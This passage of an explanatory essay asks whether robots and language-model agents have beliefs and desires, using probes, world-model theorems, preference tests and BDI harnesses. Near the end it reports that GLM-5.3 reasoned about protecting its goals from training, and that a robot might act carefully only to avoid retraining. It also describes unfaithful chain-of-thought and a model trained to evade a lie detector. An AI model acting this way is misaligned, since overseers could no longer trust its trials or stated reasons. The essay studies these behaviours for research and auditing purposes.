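| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The overall effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video mentioned. They ran the first study in November 2024. In August 2025 they repeated the comparison with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and the companion video again raised the ratings.

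In the August study, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions using answers from a fictitious language model called Theta. They agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and which video they had watched made no significant difference overall. When Theta's explanation contradicted itself, agreement fell to 62% on average, and to 57% among people who had seen the machine video. Thinking of a language model as a machine may therefore make people a little more alert to its mistakes, at least in a short task with little at stake.

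These results don't tell us whether chatbots have beliefs, because the video changed the viewers and not the chatbots. An opinion that can shift by half a point after a five-minute video reflects more than what the system can do. The results don't support Dennett's view either, because his test is whether predictions based on beliefs and desires succeed, and a popular strategy can still fail, as astrology does. To test his view, researchers could have some people predict a machine's behaviour from its supposed beliefs and others from its design, then compare how often each group was right.

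The ratings are also hard to interpret. In the August study, five capacities, including holding beliefs and having intentions, averaged 2.2, while a group that included knowing and remembering things averaged 5.2. Yet most philosophers think knowing something involves believing it. Participants may have used "knowing" to mean only storing information, or they may have had no consistent view, and the averages fit both explanations.

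### What responsibility depends on

Having beliefs and desires is one of List's three conditions for free will, which many people consider necessary for moral responsibility. The other two are having alternatives to choose from and controlling one's actions through one's mental states. Judges rely on roughly these conditions to distinguish a planned crime from harm caused by a sleepwalker.

If the care-home robot has no beliefs or desires, it can't be to blame for a bump or need an excuse for one, and the trip with the frozen camera was a malfunction. If it does have beliefs and desires, it may also meet List's other conditions for free will, since it compared three options and its estimates and penalties determined which one it took. List allows that free will comes in degrees, so the robot might have a narrow form of it.

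Having beliefs and desires would still not make a robot a suitable target for blame. Freire and colleagues define moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for one's conduct. Pauer-Studer's requirement of reflection seems most convincing here, because there is little point in blaming something that can't consider whether its principles are wrong or make amends. Freire and colleagues also separate moral agency from moral status, which depends on whether something can be harmed. Evidence that a robot has beliefs would not establish that it can suffer.

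The responsibilities of the people involved depend much less on the answer. Most of us think a dog has beliefs and desires, but when it bites someone, we hold the owner responsible. The builder of the care-home robot should have included a check for identical pictures, whether the 2.7% was a belief or only a number. Either way, the resident was bruised and the manager has to decide whether to keep using the robot. If the builder says the robot "decided" to take the short corridor, that may describe the program accurately, but the builder chose the penalties it used.

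## Looking for beliefs and desires in machines that learned their behaviour

The care-home robot stores its estimate that someone is in the short corridor in one entry and its penalty for a bump in another. An engineer can change either entry and see what the robot does. Suppose the builder instead connects the cameras and wheels to a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nobody wrote a belief base for this robot, and its behaviour depends on billions of unlabelled numbers set during training.

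Language models can already control simulated robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave several models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. When programmers write a robot's beliefs in, people can point to an entry and argue about whether it counts as a belief, but with a learned system they first have to find out whether anything inside it does the same job as the entry.

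### Why predicting text might require beliefs

Some critics think language models have no beliefs or desires. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without reference to their meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only predicts sequences of words, and that it contains knowledge in the same sense as an encyclopedia.

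Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that a system can need beliefs to achieve a goal other than truth. An investor may care only about profit, but she makes it by forming accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, a network trained only to predict text may predict better if it keeps track of what is true.

This shows only that language models could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann point to work in biology and philosophy on when an organism gains nothing by learning about its surroundings. A network might also predict a lot of text from patterns among words. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the stronger claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what these models do. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

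They also note that a language model's only behaviour is to produce text, which is weak evidence of beliefs and desires compared with an investor's purchases. A robot's movements provide more evidence. If it reports that the short corridor is empty but takes the long way round, with no other reason to avoid the short one, its movements suggest that it doesn't believe its report.

### What a probe can and cannot show

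Training has shaped a language model's answers to suit the questions it is asked, so asking it what it believes isn't enough to establish what it believes. Researchers therefore train a probe, a simple classifier, on the network's internal activity. They give the network statements that they know to be true or false and record the numbers it computes at the end of each one. The probe learns to predict from those numbers alone whether the statement is true or false.

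Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on LLaMA 30b, a language model that Meta released in 2023. They took the internal numbers from three layers of the network, so the results below are given as ranges.

| Statements in the test | Statements used to train the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other subjects, with few negations | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Other subjects, with few negations | 37–41% |
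| Negated scientific facts | All subjects, plus negated statements about companies | 53–60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. If a probe had found the network's representation of truth, it should have classified "the earth doesn't orbit the sun" about as accurately as "the earth orbits the sun". A probe that ignored negation would get most negated statements wrong, and scores of around 40% suggest that these probes partly ignored it.

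The model is old, but one cause of the failure would affect probes on newer models too. To train a probe, researchers need statements they can label with confidence. Most of those statements are also widely believed and easy to check online, so the probe may learn to detect "true and commonly believed" instead of "true". The difference matters most for statements whose truth the researchers don't know, which are the ones they would most like to test.

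Another method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. Researchers pair each statement with its negation and train the probe to give the two probabilities that add up to 1, with one close to 1 and the other close to 0. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this, the probes met both requirements but were right only 50–57% of the time. In the last layer, they gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, because they had learned to detect negation.

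The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 cannot distinguish truth from everything else. For any property, such as being commonly believed, the probability that a statement is true and has that property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks that property, is also 1.

Even a probe that did track truth might not have found a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. This person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle doesn't use them when he buys shares. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activity represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the pattern in its task, and the pattern can be wrong. *Standards for Belief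 Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for belief in particular: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use.

An engineer could test whether the care-home robot uses the information a probe finds. Suppose the probe finds a pattern that appears whenever someone is in the short corridor. The engineer produces that pattern artificially while the corridor is empty. If the robot takes another route and warns the nurse that someone is in the way, the pattern functions as a belief. If the robot's behaviour doesn't change, it doesn't use the information the probe found.

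A builder who wanted to hide something could make a model's knowledge harder to read. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to evade their own method of reading its knowledge. They recommend using the method alongside other checks in an audit.

### Recovering a world model from choices

Researchers can also look for beliefs without examining the inside of the network. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its surroundings, and that a tester can recover this model from the agent's choices.

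The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, in which every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent observes the whole state and doesn't choose its actions at random. It must also be competent, meaning that for every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. A world model here is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

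In the proof, a tester offers the agent a choice of bets. Suppose the care-home robot has a 20% chance of meeting someone each time it enters the short corridor. The tester sets it a goal that it can achieve either by meeting someone at most *r* times over its next 10 visits or by meeting someone more than *r* times. The robot must commit to one option in advance, for instance by turning left for "at most" and right for "more than".

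| *r* | Chance of at most *r* meetings | Chance of more than *r* meetings | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 89% | More than 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 62% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 68% | 32% | At most 2 |
| 3 | 88% | 12% | At most 3 |

An ideal robot switches its bet when *r* reaches 2. It would do this only if the chance of meeting someone were between about 16% and 26%, so the tester learns that the probability is in that range. With 100 visits instead of 10, the range would be about one percentage point wide. The tester can repeat this for every action in every state to assemble a complete model. An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

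If P is the true probability and P̂ is the recovered one, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When the risk of a bump is 4%, goals have up to 101 steps and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most 2.9 percentage points, so the recovered risk could be anything from 1.1% to 6.9%. An agent can achieve most of its goals and still be quite wrong about rare events, which is a problem when those events are collisions.

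The goals must take several steps because an agent that cares only about the next step has little need for probabilities. It might need to know that the long corridor is safer than the short one, but not how much safer. Richens and colleagues prove that a tester can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from such an agent, even one that always makes the best choice.

They also tried the method on agents that had learned from random movements in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This is encouraging, though a care home has far more than 20 possible states.

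### What kind of model the theorem finds

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any real agent could be competent at every goal. They prove that an imperfect agent that bases its decisions only on the current state will fall below any standard of success we choose if the goal is long enough. They therefore examine one transition at a time. For a transition probability of 20%, goals of up to 20 steps and a failure rate of 5%, they guarantee an error of at most 3.5 percentage points, compared with 13 under the original theorem. Their approach allows for a care-home robot with an accurate model of the short corridor and a very inaccurate one of the laundry room. However, their procedure needs the true probability to certify a transition, so it can confirm that part of a model is accurate but can't be used to discover anything the tester doesn't already know.

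Robots also see only part of their surroundings. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to such agents and to agents that choose partly at random. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. The tester could ask the care-home robot to bet either on meeting someone at its next visit or on finding the corridor empty several times in a row. If an ideal robot prefers to bet on 7 empty visits but not on 8, the chance of meeting someone on any one visit must be between 18.8% and 20.3%.

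In this extension, goals concern what really happens, so an agent can, oddly, achieve one without being able to tell. If goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need to know anything about the underlying world. For example, a robot whose goal was for its camera to show nobody could succeed perfectly with a camera frozen on an empty scene.

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct its surroundings. In Harding's terms, this establishes information but not use, because the theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with the information. They also make no claim about what the agent knows.

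It also reveals little about false beliefs, because it recovers the true probabilities from a competent agent. Richens and colleagues suggest a variation that assumes the agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to its own model, whether or not that model is right. The same bets then reveal what the agent takes the probabilities to be. A robot with a frozen camera would bet too often on an empty corridor, and the tester could work out its mistaken estimate. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it won't persuade anyone who denies that.

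The theorem also doesn't show where the model is located. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), the parts of a world model in today's language-model agents are usually spread across the network, its instructions, stored documents, tools and control code, which makes them hard to inspect or update. After the robot bumps into something, an engineer might work out that it had underestimated the risk and still find no single entry to correct.

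### Whether choices fit a stable ranking

If a desire can be a ranking of states, as List allows, researchers can look for desires by checking whether a model's choices fit such a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering*. They asked language models to choose the outcome they preferred from each of many pairs, and repeated the questions with the outcomes in reverse order. They then looked for a set of numbers, one for each outcome, that would predict the answers.

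The numbers predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The three comparisons have eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are cycles, so random answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The largest models produced one less than 1% of the time.

Chance can't explain such consistency, but a network could produce it without having desires. If it has learned how people usually rank outcomes, it could reproduce their ranking without being disposed to bring about any of those outcomes. A ranking counts as a desire only if it also affects what the agent does. If the care-home robot answers that a ten-minute delay is better than bumping into someone, the builder should check that it waits when someone is in the way.

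The way researchers question a model also affects their results. A model that always picks the first option will pick each outcome half the time if researchers ask in both orders. Averaging the results makes the model look indifferent between the outcomes, when it is only choosing by position.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that language models' answers about cultural values varied greatly with the format of the questions. This weakens the case for calling the ranking a desire. We would expect someone who minded bumps to show it whether we asked for a rating, a choice between two outcomes or a route. The finding doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues, though, because choices can be consistent within one format and still change in another.

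Some variation is reasonable, since wording can carry information. Levinstein and Herrmann mention a similar debate about people whose choices change when economists describe the same options differently. These people may be treating the description as information. If a nurse says "quickly, please", the robot has a reason to put more weight on time. But it has no reason to take a riskier route just because the nurse mentioned the short corridor first.

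### A party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that the best case for machine beliefs and desires comes from language agents, which combine a language model with a program that lets it remember and plan. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory that includes its goals. The program keeps a plain-English record of what the resident observes, and the language model rates how important each memory is, draws general conclusions and writes a plan for the day. The resident can revise the plan as things happen.

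One resident had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every other resident, invited them all, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without this goal, very little would connect those conversations or explain why a party gradually took shape.

They identify a belief with a sentence in the agent's memory, and a desire with one that begins "You desire that". They then compare such agents with the main philosophical theories.

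| Theory | What it requires | Result for language agents |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true | They have beliefs and desires |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as the behaviour of a rational agent | They have beliefs and desires |
| Wide dispositionalism | The right dispositions, including dispositions to have conscious experiences | If they are not conscious, they are borderline cases |
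| Hedonic theory of desire | Being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that one has got what one wants | If they are not conscious, they have no desires |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider representationalism, which requires suitable states inside the agent and is probably the majority view among philosophers of mind. The stored sentences are natural candidates for these states, because the program gives them to the language model whenever it makes a plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that almost all the theories they discuss allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. They think the exceptions require too much, arguing that we could learn that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious.

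McDermott's test of renaming entries has a different result here. Renaming an entry made no difference to the hand-written program, but if someone replaced "party" with "G0034" in the resident's memory, the language model could no longer plan for a party. The words themselves affect what the agent does, so they are more than notes for the programmer. But the language model may be responding to them as it would to the opening of a story about someone who wants to hold a party.

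### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks some questions and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, so it had apparently never settled on one.

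The same could be true of the chatbot's desires. The network in the care-home robot might produce "I want the residents to be safe" because its instructions describe a careful assistant. If the instructions described a reckless courier, the same network might produce the opposite, so it seems wrong to say that the network itself wants either thing.

This is a good reason not to infer a network's desires from what its current character says. It is a weaker reason not to attribute desires to the whole robot. If the instructions always describe a careful assistant, and this leads the robot to brake, wait and ask for help in many different situations, then something in the robot is reliably guiding it towards safety. That protects a resident who steps into its path, even if we call it a role. The important issue is how stable the role is. If a visitor can make the robot act as a reckless courier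 by saying two sentences, its desire for anyone's safety was weak at best.

The game also suggests a way to test for intentions. An engineer can save the robot's state just after it announces that it will take the long corridor and run it from that point many times. If the robot takes the short corridor in half of the runs, with nothing new to justify the change, the announcement didn't express a settled plan.

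### When the stated reason isn't the real one

A language model can write out its reasoning before it acts, and this reasoning looks like direct evidence of what it wants. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

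Taken at face value, this is closer to a desire than a preference between two written outcomes is, because it connects a goal with a prediction about training and an action that would preserve the goal. It would also complicate the builder's tests. A robot might drive carefully during its trials because it minds bumps, or because it predicts that the builder would retrain it for driving carelessly, and its behaviour in the trials would be the same either way.

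But the written reasoning may not be what produced the action. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then picked A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. When explaining their answers, they gave other reasons and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

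In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. The rate may be different for newer models, but the results show that a fluent chain of reasoning can leave out the consideration that decided the answer.

The fault resembles the hidden test setting that always sent the care-home robot down the short corridor while the robot gave a sensible explanation. An engineer could find that setting in the code or the log. With a language model, the network produces the explanation as well as the behaviour, so the engineer has to experiment. If the robot says it hurried because the medicine was urgent, the engineer can run the same trip with medicine that isn't urgent. If the robot hurries just as much, urgency wasn't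 the reason.

### Putting a BDI structure around a language model

A builder can design the program that surrounds the network so that some of these states are visible again. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this program the harness. It assembles the model's instructions, processes its answers, keeps records and operates tools.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* maps the parts of a BDI program onto the parts of an agentic AI system. The system's memory holds its beliefs. Its desires are the goals and limits that come from users and policies, and its intentions are the plans and tool calls it has adopted.

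The chapter's example is an agent that looks after a fleet of self-driving vehicles. When a vehicle overheats, the language model suggests that recent fast charging and hot weather have unbalanced the battery cells, and proposes collecting more temperature readings and running a simulation. The harness checks that the suggestion fits known faults and that the agent has permission for each step. If the simulated risk is too high, the harness allows a reversible reduction in power and alerts a person. If any check fails, the agent leaves the vehicle alone and asks for help.

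In the care-home robot, the model might output "the short corridor is empty" as a candidate belief. The harness could record the camera as the source, note the time and stop using the belief after a minute. If the robot bumped into something, an engineer could inspect this entry.

Many builders are leaving beliefs and goals out of their designs. Agiollo and Omicini warn of "eliminativism", the view that designers no longer need such notions once a learned model performs well. They think this view harms the engineering of larger systems. They also observe that many language-model agents already keep a written description of their surroundings, which would fit easily into a belief base.

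Adding the structure doesn't automatically improve what an agent does. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three agents supply food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. In some runs, each agent wrote down its beliefs, and a program translated them into logic and checked for contradictions, which the agent had up to three attempts to remove. In some runs, the agents also wrote down what they expected the others to do.

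GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, did well with or without these additions, while the results of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B varied widely. Weaker models often predicted their partners' actions wrongly and then coordinated badly. The logical check prevented some errors, but vague English limited its value. It also tests only whether beliefs are consistent with each other, so it would pass both "the camera reports nobody" and "the corridor is empty" even if the camera were frozen.

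### The network's attitudes and the robot's

A robot's harness and its network can represent the same corridor differently. Suppose a nurse reports that a resident has fallen there, and the harness stores this as a belief. The camera's view is blocked, and a probe suggests that the network still represents the corridor as empty. If the harness keeps the robot out, the stored report is guiding the robot, and we should say that the robot believes someone is there. The network's representation may still affect the sentences it produces, so the robot could tell a visitor that the corridor is clear while refusing to enter it.

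The robot as a whole can also have different principles from its network. If the harness blocks every route with a risk above 2%, the robot avoids such routes, even if the network would have chosen one with a risk of 4%. In the same way, a company can have a safety policy that the employee who carries it out thinks is silly. But if the network keeps proposing only the short corridor, the harness will keep blocking it and the medicine won't arrive. The robot then lacks what Shea calls unity of purpose.

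Evidence for beliefs and desires therefore has to be about the same system that supposedly has them. Probes examine the network alone, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument concerns the network together with its memory and planning program. The bets of Richens and colleagues test whatever produces the choices. If the harness uses a table to look up the risk of a bump, the tester may work out what is in the table and learn nothing about the network.

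The difference matters in practice when the care home replaces the language model with a newer one. The reports and rules stored in the harness remain, but anything represented only in the old network is lost. If the old network had learned to slow down near a particular resident's door and nobody had written that down, the robot may now drive past at full speed. A builder could catch this by repeating the driving tests after the change, before the robot goes back into use.
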